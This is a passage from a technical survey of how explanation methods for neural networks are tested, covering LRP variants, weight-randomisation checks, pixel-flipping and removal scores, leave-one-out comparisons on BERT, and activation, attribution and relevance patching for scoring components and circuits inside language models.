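Composite LRP, the usual recommendation for image classifiers, solves only part of the problem. On VGG-16, randomising the weights changed its maps, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole regions. On ResNet-50, it still converged across the whole picture, because the last convolutional stage has only 7 by 7 positions, which a few layers can mix.

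Another remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen one. In the P and Q example, subtracting the "dog" map from the "cat" map after five layers leaves about 0.01 and −0.01. Rescaling can make this difference look vivid, but the resulting picture shows only the small part of the relevance that still depends on the class.

How much this matters depends on what the method is used for. Sixt and colleagues accept that z-plus may be adequate for finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are predictive and a scan contains no competing object. But it is a poor choice for explaining why a network preferred one class to another.

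### Objections to the test

Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules do badly on tests that randomise a network's weights, but they beat gradient methods on tests that cover parts of the image. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause and found two faults in the weight test.

One is that the test rewards noise. Many studies compare maps by structural similarity (SSIM), which includes this factor for each pair of matching patches, A and B:

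(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

C is a small constant. If a method produces unrelated noise each time, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so they have an advantage unrelated to how well they describe the model.

The other fault is that randomising from the top leaves much of the calculation intact. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of the same size, and the more active group's total contribution to a randomised neuron is positive. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the weaker group has only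 about a 3 per cent chance of contributing as much.

Redundant paths preserve even more of the signal when a layer is randomised. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer as well as through it. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the originals. The LRP map hardly changed, because most of the relevance had come through the skip connection. This stability was correct, although it would count against LRP in the randomisation test.

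Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the tasks in the original experiments confounded the results, so some methods may have appeared insensitive to the model because of the task. For instance, almost any explanation of an image showing a white digit on a black background will highlight the digit.

These objections justify some similarity between the maps, but they don't vindicate z-plus. Its maps for different classes are nearly identical even in a trained network with unchanged weights, and the convergence measure also uses that network, starting from random relevance. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a pass-or-fail check and object only to using it to rank the methods that pass.

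*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a different explanation of the insensitivity. A ReLU neuron tends to be active when its weights resemble its input. Rules that discard negative terms add up the weights of active neurons, so the result resembles the input even if the weights are random. Unlike the rank-one theorem, this explanation also covers guided backpropagation.

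Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in VGG16's top layers to zero instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. They argue that if convergence to rank one had occurred, no change to the top layers would have affected the maps. That is true of complete convergence, but convergence in convolutional layers is partly local, so the upper layers still have some influence on where relevance goes. They also found that starting from only the weakest active neurons in a high layer gave much the same map as starting from the strongest, and they take this as evidence against the role of strong activations. Convergence to rank one would also produce this result for z-plus.

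### Revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues developed two versions of the test to deal with these faults. One of them, smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), averages each explanation over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing maps. It also randomises from the input upward, so that trained features don't survive in the lower layers. Averaging made the gradient methods look worse and barely affected z-plus or guided backpropagation, as one would expect if noise had made the gradient methods look better than they were. On VGG-16, however, the largest gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34.

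Efficient MPRT doesn't compare maps at all. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and calculates their entropy, which is highest when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. It then randomises the whole network and measures the relative rise:

result = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The reasoning is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful explanation of it should be less orderly. Using entropy avoids the bias of SSIM, but binning the scores discards their positions in the image. If randomisation moved every high score from the dog to the sky, the entropy would stay the same, so the result would be zero.

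The new test changed the ranking of the methods considerably and placed guided backpropagation above the gradient. No method was best on every task. Explanations made of random numbers usually ranked low, but in some settings they narrowly beat the epsilon rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests for reliability, from 0 to 1. One of the revised tests scored highest in all 16 comparisons, but its lead over the original ranged from almost nothing to 0.14, and no test scored above 0.74.

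Every method tested produced somewhat different explanations when the weights changed, so all of them, including z-plus, pass if any change counts as a pass. This is compatible with the failure that Sixt and colleagues found, because a z-plus map depends heavily on the lower layers, and randomising the whole network changes those too. Randomising the whole network can therefore fail to expose a method that ignores only the later layers.

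Recent results confirm that the outcome of a randomisation test depends heavily on the measure of similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, a method that divides a network into streams with non-negative weights. After the last three layers of VGG16 were randomised, SplitLRP's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but a structural similarity of only about 0.5.

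*qZACH-ViT* (2026) found the opposite problem with cosine similarity. The maps built into its image classifier kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after complete randomisation, yet their top tenth of patches overlapped with the original top tenth hardly more than expected by chance. Smooth positive maps always have high cosine similarity. The pairs (10, 11) and (11, 10), for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.995 although they rank the two inputs in opposite orders. A value of 0.99 is therefore weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, but the 0.999999 for z-plus is much harder to attribute to this effect.

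Results also vary with the kind of model. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) randomised all the weights of a weather-forecasting network at once, using five random seeds, and found that Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did fairly well.

Zimmermann and colleagues compare the paths that relevance takes through the network instead of the final maps. Their measure can distinguish a trained network from a randomised one even when the two maps look alike. The paths run through the randomised layers, so some difference is inevitable, but the result suggests that a method can lose information about those layers when it adds up all the paths that end at the same pixel.

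A failed test is strong evidence against a method when the randomisation clearly changed the network's calculation but the map stayed the same, because the method must be ignoring the weights that changed. A pass rules out only that fault. Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that used the weights to seed a random-number generator would pass because its map would change completely with every new set of weights, but the map would explain nothing. The plain gradient passes legitimately, but it still gives no credit to Ana or Ben for holding the door shut.

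## Removing inputs to compare methods on faithfulness

Randomisation tests can rule a method out, but they can't rank the methods that pass. To rank them, researchers usually remove inputs in the order of their scores and record how the output changes. Removing the highest-scoring inputs should change the output a lot, and removing the lowest-scoring ones should change it little. The test works on any model and doesn't require knowing the correct scores in advance.

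### Pixel-flipping

Bach and colleagues introduced the test, called pixel-flipping, in the same 2015 paper as LRP. The researcher sorts the pixels by score, replaces the top one with a placeholder such as black or the average colour, runs the network and records the output for the chosen class. The researcher then replaces the next pixel as well, and so on down the list. The outputs form a curve. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes a version in which a smaller area under the curve means a better explanation. Other papers report the area over the curve, which is the average fall in output, so a larger number is better.

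Many studies replace a small region of the image at each step instead of one pixel. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) calls this region perturbation. With text, researchers mask tokens.

Removing inputs from the top of the ranking is called "most relevant first". Many studies also remove them from the bottom, "least relevant first", where a good method should keep the output high for as long as possible. Some studies start from an empty input and add parts back. Adding inputs from one end of a ranking produces the same altered inputs as removing them from the other end, so this isn't an independent test. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024), which used both removal and addition curves on short film-review texts, notes that the two contain the same values in reverse order.

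The ranking of methods can depend on how much of the input is removed. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared occlusion, Integrated Gradients and LRP on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With Integrated Gradients, the output fell by far the fastest at first but then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are small changes that mislead a network without removing anything a person would consider important. Occlusion and LRP did not produce them. A steep early fall can therefore mean that a method has identified inputs where small changes mislead the network, rather than the evidence the network normally uses.

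### Two copies and a smaller input

Redundancy can also reverse the ranking. Take the function

y = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.3x₃

with all three inputs at 1, so that y is 1.3. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are copies, as Ana and Ben were at the door. Leave-one-out gives them nothing and gives x₃ a score of 0.3, so it ranks x₃ first. Shapley values give the copies 0.5 each and x₃ 0.3, so they rank the copies first. Removing the most relevant inputs first gives these outputs:

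| Inputs removed | Leave-one-out order (x₃, x₁, x₂) | Shapley order (x₁, x₂, x₃) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| One | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Two | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |

If we stop after one removal, leave-one-out wins, as it always does, because it ranks inputs by the effect of removing each one alone. If we stop after two, Shapley values win easily. The average output over one and two removals is 1.0 for leave-one-out and 0.8 for Shapley values, so the area under the curve also favours Shapley values.

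The area is still not a good way to find important groups. Suppose there are k copies instead of two, and the score is the sum of the outputs after each of the first k removals. Removing all the copies first gives 1.3 for k − 1 steps and then 0.3, a total of 1.3k − 1. Removing the small input first gives 1.0 every time, a total of k. Removing the copies first gives the lower, better total only if 0.3k is less than 1, which means at most three copies. With four, an explanation gets the best possible score by ranking the small input above all the copies, even though the copies together contribute more than three times as much.

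In this example, the area agrees with Shapley values for any number of copies k, because each copy's Shapley value is also 1/k. Both measure the effect per input removed. A method can therefore do well on this test even if it gives each copy less credit as the number of copies grows.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

As with occlusion, the score in pixel-flipping may fall simply because the altered picture is unlike the training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this one of pixel-flipping's most fatal flaws. It compared several explanation methods with random masking on VGG-16 and concluded that isolated pixels and lost information both contribute to the fall.

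The effect can be large even when removed pixels are replaced with values from a blurred copy of the picture. Lee and colleagues used this replacement when they tested DynamicLRP, their software for applying LRP to any architecture. On VGG16, removing pixels in random order produced an area over the curve of 2.40, while SmoothGrad, the best method for finding damaging pixels, reached only 2.87.

Researchers have tried three main remedies. ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test picture with placeholders and trains a new network on the altered pictures. Because the new network was trained with placeholders, a fall in its accuracy should reflect lost information. But it is no longer the network we wanted to explain. Suppose a network uses only one of two thermometers that always agree. A correct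 explanation gives that thermometer all the credit, but if we remove it and retrain, the new network uses the other one and loses no accuracy, so the correct explanation looks worthless. ROAR also requires training a new network for each method at each amount removed.

Retraining has another weakness. If a method always highlights the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that a retrained network can learn to recognise. Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (remove and debias) in 2022 to address this. ROAD keeps the original network and fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the hole hard to detect. However, if the neighbours carry the same information, filling the gap puts back what the test was supposed to remove. If one of two agreeing thermometers were removed, estimating its reading from the other would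 give exactly the right value, and the output wouldn't change.

A cheaper remedy, which Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff developed in 2024, combines the two removal orders:

result = area under the least-relevant-first curve − area under the most-relevant-first curve

If unnatural inputs lower both curves by the same amount, subtracting one curve from the other cancels the effect. A random ranking then scores about zero, as it did in Lee and colleagues' test. Most recent studies of LRP use this measure, which we call the removal score in the rest of this section.

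The subtraction cancels only the damage that both curves share. Suppose scattered grey dots confuse a network more than one solid grey area does. A method with scattered high scores and a solid block of low scores would then have an advantage, because the dots would lower only its most-relevant-first curve.

Combining the curves also hides differences between methods. On VGG16, SmoothGrad did better than DynamicLRP when the most relevant pixels were removed first, with an area over the curve of 2.87 against 2.65. DynamicLRP did better when the least relevant pixels were removed first, with 0.88 against 1.37, since a smaller fall is better in that test. The removal score puts DynamicLRP ahead overall, by 1.77 to 1.50, even though SmoothGrad was better at finding the pixels whose removal does the most harm.

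In the three-input example, averaging over one and two removals gives Shapley values a removal score of 0.2 and leave-one-out a score of −0.2, which is worse than removing inputs in random order. Yet each leave-one-out score correctly measures the effect of removing that input alone.

### Comparing LRP with leave-one-out

You et al. used leave-one-out as the standard for judging the two main LRP methods for transformers. CP-LRP gives all of an attention head's credit to the values, while AttnLRP also credits the attention weights.

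One example is the product x₁x₂x₃ at the values 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. AttnLRP splits credit for products equally between their factors, so its scores depend on which multiplication comes first.

| Order of multiplication | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Setting any of the three factors to zero makes the whole product zero, so leave-one-out gives each the same score. These scores add up to 72, three times the output, so no method that conserves relevance could match their size. AttnLRP also differs from leave-one-out in ranking, because it scores one factor above the others.

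To see whether this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues trained two small networks with linear attention, which has no softmax, to recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied their matrices in a different order. The AttnLRP scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1, and both sets were almost uncorrelated with leave-one-out (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both networks, as implementation invariance requires, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. A method can therefore satisfy implementation invariance and still disagree with leave-one-out.

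In the main experiment, You and colleagues used BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, trained to classify sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset) and whole reviews (IMDB) as positive or negative. They masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. The table includes attention rollout, which multiplies a transformer's attention weights together across layers and ignores the rest of the model.

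| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal score | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has a slightly better removal score. The difference of 0.04 is too small to mean much. When You and colleagues applied CP-LRP's treatment of attention in every layer except the first, the removal score rose from 0.79 to 0.98, while the correlation with leave-one-out stayed at 0.52. Changing that one layer thus affected the removal score almost five times as much as switching between the two methods.

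The difference in correlation with leave-one-out is more systematic. Using CP-LRP's treatment of attention in only the last six layers raised AttnLRP's correlation on SST from 0.22 to 0.55, compared with 0.29 when it was used in only the first six. Most of AttnLRP's disagreement with leave-one-out on SST therefore comes from how it handles attention in the later layers.

You et al. suggest two reasons, both involving the softmax. The softmax gives equal weights by default, which can lead AttnLRP to distribute relevance that isn't due to any input. AttnLRP's linear approximation can also miss the large change when a token is removed entirely.

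On IMDB, the two correlations are almost equal, and no mixture of the methods raised them above 0.30. You et al. think this may be because longer texts contain more correlated features, which would make it an effect of redundancy.

### Is leave-one-out a fair standard?

In the three-input example, leave-one-out gives the inputs scores of 0, 0 and 0.3, while their Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The correlation between the two sets of scores is −1. A study that used leave-one-out as its standard would therefore give Shapley values the lowest possible rating, even though ranking the inputs by Shapley value gives the better removal score.

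Long reviews are likely to repeat the same evidence many times. If a reviewer calls a film wonderful, moving and superb, masking any one of these words may hardly change the classifier's output. Each word's leave-one-out score would then be close to zero and could depend mostly on side effects of the masking. If a method credited all three words, its scores would correlate poorly with the leave-one-out scores, but that would be weak evidence against the method.

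Leave-one-out's removal scores support this reading. If the effects of removing tokens added up, no other ranking could beat leave-one-out, but on IMDB both LRP methods score more than twice as high. Leave-one-out does worse than they do at both ends of the ranking, as it does in the three-input example. Part of the gap may arise because the removal curves for IMDB were computed by masking blocks of 16 tokens to save time, while leave-one-out masked single tokens.

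On SST, where the curves came from masking single tokens, leave-one-out had mixed results. It was the best method when the least relevant words were removed first, with an average output of 1.11, compared with 1.00 for CP-LRP and 0.88 for AttnLRP. When the most relevant words were removed first, where lower is better, it scored 0.33, compared with 0.05 for AttnLRP. So it was good at finding words the classifier didn't need, but poor at finding the words that lowered the output most when removed together.

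Leave-one-out is a fair standard for predicting the effect of changing one word, but not for identifying which words a prediction depends on when several can substitute for one another. A better standard for that purpose would also mask groups of words. The amount of computation grows quickly with group size, because a 200-token review has 19,900 pairs of tokens and more than 1.3 million sets of three.

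### Results from recent studies

Researchers have also used removal tests to compare methods on much larger language models, on vision transformers and, most recently, on models of living cells. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, tested explanations of models that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes.

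The table gives removal scores unless it names another measure. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different outputs, placeholders and step sizes. PA-LRP, by Bakish and colleagues, extends AttnLRP by also giving credit to each token's position.

| Study | Model and data | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Achtibat and colleagues | ViT-B-16, photographs | AttnLRP 6.19, CP-LRP with gamma rule 6.06, Kernel SHAP 4.71, CP-LRP with epsilon rule 2.53, Integrated Gradients 1.54 |
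| Achtibat and colleagues | LLaMA 2 7B, IMDB reviews | AttnLRP 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72, Integrated Gradients 1.23 |
| Achtibat and colleagues | LLaMA 2 7B, next word on Wikipedia | AttnLRP 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85, Integrated Gradients 4.05 |
| Bakish and colleagues | LLaMA 2 7B, IMDB reviews (area under the curve in the generation test, higher is better) | PA-LRP 0.796, AttnLRP 0.779 |
| Bakish and colleagues | DeiT-Base, photographs (least relevant first, higher is better) | PA-LRP 55.0, AttnLRP 52.2 |
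| Bakish and colleagues | DeiT-Base, photographs (most relevant first, lower is better) | PA-LRP 9.9, AttnLRP 10.8 |
| Lee and colleagues | ViT-B-16, photographs | DynamicLRP 1.46, AttnLRP 1.46, Integrated Gradients 0.10 |
| Lee and colleagues | VGG16, photographs | DynamicLRP 1.77, LRP in the Zennit library 1.69, SmoothGrad 1.50 |
| You and colleagues | BERT-base, SST sentences | AttnLRP 0.83, CP-LRP 0.79, Integrated Gradients 0.12 |
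| You and colleagues | BERT-base, IMDB reviews | CP-LRP 6.75, AttnLRP 6.36, Integrated Gradients −0.72 |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Pythia-410M, cell types | AttnLRP 1.28, CP-LRP 1.20, Integrated Gradients 1.16 |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Gemma2-2B, cell types | CP-LRP 1.09, AttnLRP 0.95, Integrated Gradients 0.07 |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | scGPT, cell types | AttnLRP 5.14, CP-LRP 4.95, Integrated Gradients −1.58 |

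Some version of LRP ranks first in every row. LRP's lead over gradient-based methods is usually large and appears for photographs, text and genes. Integrated Gradients is inconsistent. It comes close to LRP on Pythia-410M but does worse than a random order on scGPT.

The five studies may overstate the size of LRP's lead. Four of them come from researchers who have developed LRP methods and had every reason to set those methods up well. The comparisons also include few of the strongest influence-based methods. Kernel SHAP took too much computation on large language models, so Achtibat and colleagues ran it only on vision transformers, where it did better than every method except the two LRP versions with the gamma rule.

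In those ViT-B-16 results, the choice of rule mattered more than whether the method credited the attention weights. Changing the epsilon rule to the gamma rule in CP-LRP raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06. Also crediting the attention weights, which is the main difference between CP-LRP and AttnLRP, raised it only to 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that vision transformers still need a carefully tuned γ.

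Neither AttnLRP nor CP-LRP is consistently more faithful. AttnLRP did clearly better on LLaMA 2, but CP-LRP did better on Gemma2-2B and on BERT with the same IMDB reviews. Some of the variation may arise because implementations labelled CP-LRP differ in how they treat the feed-forward layers.

DynamicLRP's tie with AttnLRP on ViT-B-16 is less informative than it looks, because Lee and colleagues configured their software to behave like AttnLRP. It also skipped the softmax, as CP-LRP does. The tie shows that general-purpose software can reproduce the results of code written for one architecture. (The paper's text and captions disagree about which of two image collections went with which network.)

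On language models, PA-LRP beat AttnLRP in 19 of 20 comparisons, mostly by small margins. The generation test in the table starts from an empty text and adds tokens in order of relevance. Scores for position alone did about as well as AttnLRP's, which Bakish and colleagues take as a sign that earlier methods missed an important signal.

The gain also depends on collecting the positive positional scores from every layer. Without this step, PA-LRP's result in the generation test fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779.

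Bakish and colleagues tested PA-LRP on photographs with three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT, explaining both the predicted class and the correct class. PA-LRP scored best in all six comparisons when the least relevant patches were removed first, but in only three when the most relevant were removed first. This resembles the split between DynamicLRP and SmoothGrad on VGG16, and it suggests that papers should publish both curves along with the difference between them.

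### Explaining models of single cells

The single-cell study shows how researchers can use an explanation that has passed a removal test, and what they still can't conclude from it. Two of its three models, from the Cell2Sentence family, are language models that read a cell's most active genes as text, listed in order of activity. The third, scGPT, reads each gene's name together with its activity. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the models' internal representations to identify types of blood and brain cells.

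They used the removal score to choose LRP over the alternatives and then to choose the best combination of LRP rules for each model, so the winning scores are slightly inflated. But LRP's lead doesn't depend on the choice of rules, because both versions of LRP in the table beat every other method on all three models.

The researchers then compared the relevance scores with marker genes, which biologists already use to recognise each cell type. The markers ranked much higher by relevance than by activity. For 22 closely related subtypes of blood cell, the markers also ranked higher when the model's prediction was correct than when it was wrong.

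Scores for single genes left out an important part of the calculation. Some pairs of related subtypes share two marker genes, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how much these genes contributed to telling the subtypes apart. The shared markers had almost no relevance on their own and mattered mainly in combination with the cell's other genes. This interaction is the opposite of redundancy, but it complicates a removal test in the same way, because the effect of removing one gene depends on which others are still there.

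In a further experiment, the researchers simulated cells with 128 genes and a known network of which genes regulate which. They trained a model to predict how altering one gene affects a cell. Deleting the input that identifies the altered gene reduced the correlation between predicted and actual changes from 0.506 to 0.035, so the model relied on that input. The input's relevance had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the changes in output that the deletion caused.

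The scores were much less useful for discovering how the genes regulate one another. In a test designed to imitate real research, the analyst knew only which of the six most affected genes were direct targets of the altered one. The relevance scores matched the true targets no better than they matched randomly rewired networks in which every gene kept the same number of links. They picked out genes that changed a lot but didn't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. The researchers warn against treating such scores as discoveries about biology, even when the scores describe the model well.

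### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

A related test leaves the input intact and checks whether the highest-scoring token lies inside the answer to a question about a passage of text. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP's top token fell inside the correct answer 96 per cent of the time on Mixtral 8x7B, compared with 50 per cent for CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL, the figures were closer, at 94 and 91 per cent.

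Achtibat and colleagues call this a test of plausibility, and note that it assumes the model relies only on the answer itself. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test but presented it as evidence of faithfulness. For Flan-T5-large, the token that DynamicLRP credited most was inside the model's own answer 98.6 per cent of the time. But a model also has to use the question to find the answer, so an explanation that gave most of its credit to a word in the question could be faithful and still fail the test.

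One explanation method can be more faithful than another but less plausible. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022), in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, trained networks to recognise from brain scans what a person was doing or feeling, such as moving a hand or being in pain. The scans came from 146 people in three experiments. The researchers judged faithfulness by whether a method identified the parts of the scan that the network needed for accurate predictions. They judged plausibility by comparing its maps with a standard statistical analysis of which brain regions respond in each state.

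LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients were generally more faithful, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation agreed better with the standard analysis. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend the first three for studying how a network reaches its decisions, and the other three for studying the brain.

Suppressors are one possible reason for the conflict. A faithful map should include a brain region that the network uses only to cancel noise, but a standard analysis would leave it out.

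## Testing credit given to components inside language models

A heatmap of input tokens can show that a language model relied on a name in the prompt, but not which parts of the network detected the name or passed it on to the output. To learn that, researchers score internal components such as attention heads, single neurons and whole feed-forward layers. They also score learned features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons identified by a separately trained network, usually a sparse autoencoder. A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task, along with the connections between them.

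### Activation patching

The standard way to test a component is activation patching, which replaces the component's activation with its value on another prompt. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from one of the most studied tasks, identifying the indirect object of a sentence. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the model should continue with "Mary". In a second prompt, the names swap roles, so the right answer is "John".

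Suppose the logit for "Mary" is 4 higher than the logit for "John" on the first prompt. The researcher runs that prompt again, but gives one attention head the activation it had on the second prompt, and the gap falls to 1. The head's effect is 1 − 4 = −3, so it was supporting "Mary". Because the two prompts differ only in the names, the test doesn't measure the effect of anything they share, such as the grammar that calls for a name.

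Testing each component takes a separate forward pass. This is manageable for the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, but the model also has more than 450,000 neurons, and testing all of them would take that many passes for every pair of prompts.

Activation patching applies leave-one-out inside the network, so it also gives little credit to either of two heads when both supply the name "Mary".

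### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the same effects from a gradient:

estimate = (activation on second prompt − activation on first prompt) × slope of the output at the first prompt

If the activation is a vector, the method does this for each entry and adds the results. It needs two forward passes to record the activations and one backward pass to compute the slopes, however many components there are. It is gradient times input with the second prompt as the baseline, so it also assumes a constant slope.

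Attribution patching's assumption of linearity can fail at a single neuron. Suppose a component's activation is the input to a GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, and patching raises that input from −1 to 0. The GELU's output rises by about 0.16, but attribution patching predicts a fall of about 0.08 because the GELU's slope at −1 is about −0.08.

### Relevance patching

In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduce relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient from LRP instead of by the slope. The coefficient summarises how the layers above divide their relevance, and LRP multiplies it by a component's activation to get the component's relevance. RelP therefore combines the influence-based and propagation-based approaches, and it takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

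For the GELU, the LRP coefficient is the ratio of output to input, which is 0.16 at −1.

| Input after patching from −1 | Actual change in output | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.17 | 0.32 |

RelP is exact when the patch moves the input to zero, because the ratio of output to input is the slope of a straight line through the origin. For the larger patch, it predicts a change in the right direction but only a third as large as the actual change. It does not help with a ReLU neuron that is switched off, because the neuron's slope and ratio are both zero.

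Jafari and colleagues tested attribution patching and RelP on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. They treated the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant, used the ratio rule for activation functions and the basic rule for weighted sums, and split credit equally at the multiplicative gates in Qwen2 and Gemma2. They used no special rule for attention. The table gives each method's correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

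| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
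| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |

RelP improves on attribution patching most for feed-forward outputs, especially in GPT-2. For attention outputs, attribution patching was already accurate in six of the eight models, and in GPT-2 Small it did slightly better than RelP. Effects in the residual stream are hard to estimate from gradients because the activations are large and pass through layer normalisation, which is far from linear over such big changes. RelP did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where no correlation was above 0.62. One model is too few to tell whether the method gets worse with size.

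Patching can also be done in the other direction. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes RelP on the altered prompt to estimate the effect of restoring a component's original activation there. The direction matters when two components are redundant. Removing Ana or Ben changes nothing while the other still holds the door shut, but if both are gone, bringing either one back shuts it again.

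### Scoring whole circuits

Agreement with activation patching shows how well a method predicts the effect of changing one component. It doesn't show whether the top-ranked components can do the task together. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, test this directly. They keep the highest-scoring components, give everything else its activation from the second prompt, and measure how much of the model's original preference survives:

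faithfulness = (circuit's preference − preference with everything replaced) / (full model's preference − preference with everything replaced)

If the full model scores "Mary" 4 higher than "John", the model with everything replaced scores "John" 4 higher than "Mary", and the circuit scores "Mary" 2 higher than "John", faithfulness is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. The benchmark repeats this calculation for circuits of different sizes, and the area under the resulting curve is the circuit performance ratio, or CPR. A second measure, CMD, is the distance between that curve and 1, so it penalises circuits that overshoot the full model as well as those that fall short.

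In November 2025, Arad and colleagues published results from a competition on this benchmark. Three of its tests include exact patching of every connection between components.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching with Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
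| Best ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

The ensemble averages the scores from three versions of attribution patching and a method that learns which connections to remove. On Qwen-2.5, averaging gradients along a path beat the exact measurement that attribution patching is meant to approximate. These rankings included no layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) method.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared both families on the same circuits. The table gives averages over twelve model-task combinations, with attention heads and feed-forward layers as the components. Compactness is the share of prompts on which the circuit still favors the original answer, averaged with more weight on small circuits.

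| Method | CPR | Compactness | Passes through the model per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 500 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 | 100–1,000 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1,000–10,000 |
| Exact patching | 1.15 | 0.41 | 63,000–144,000 |
| RelP, ordinary gradient through attention | 0.85 | 0.29 | 100–1,000 |
| RelP, attention weights held constant | 0.72 | 0.26 | 100–1,000 |
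| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 | 100–1,000 |

In practice, the lowest CPR score is 0.25, because a circuit that recovers nothing until it contains the whole model still gets that much from the last stretch of the curve. Attribution patching scored at or near this minimum on half of the tests, but a different implementation of it scored between 0.77 and 0.95 on the ten tests for which Arora and colleagues report a result. The scores can therefore depend heavily on details of the code.

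AttnLRP matches Integrated Gradients on CPR with a tenth of the passes. So a propagation-based method can do as well as a good influence-based one, but the results aren't evidence that propagation is inherently better. RelP's middling scores show that a high correlation with activation patching on one task doesn't guarantee a good circuit on others.

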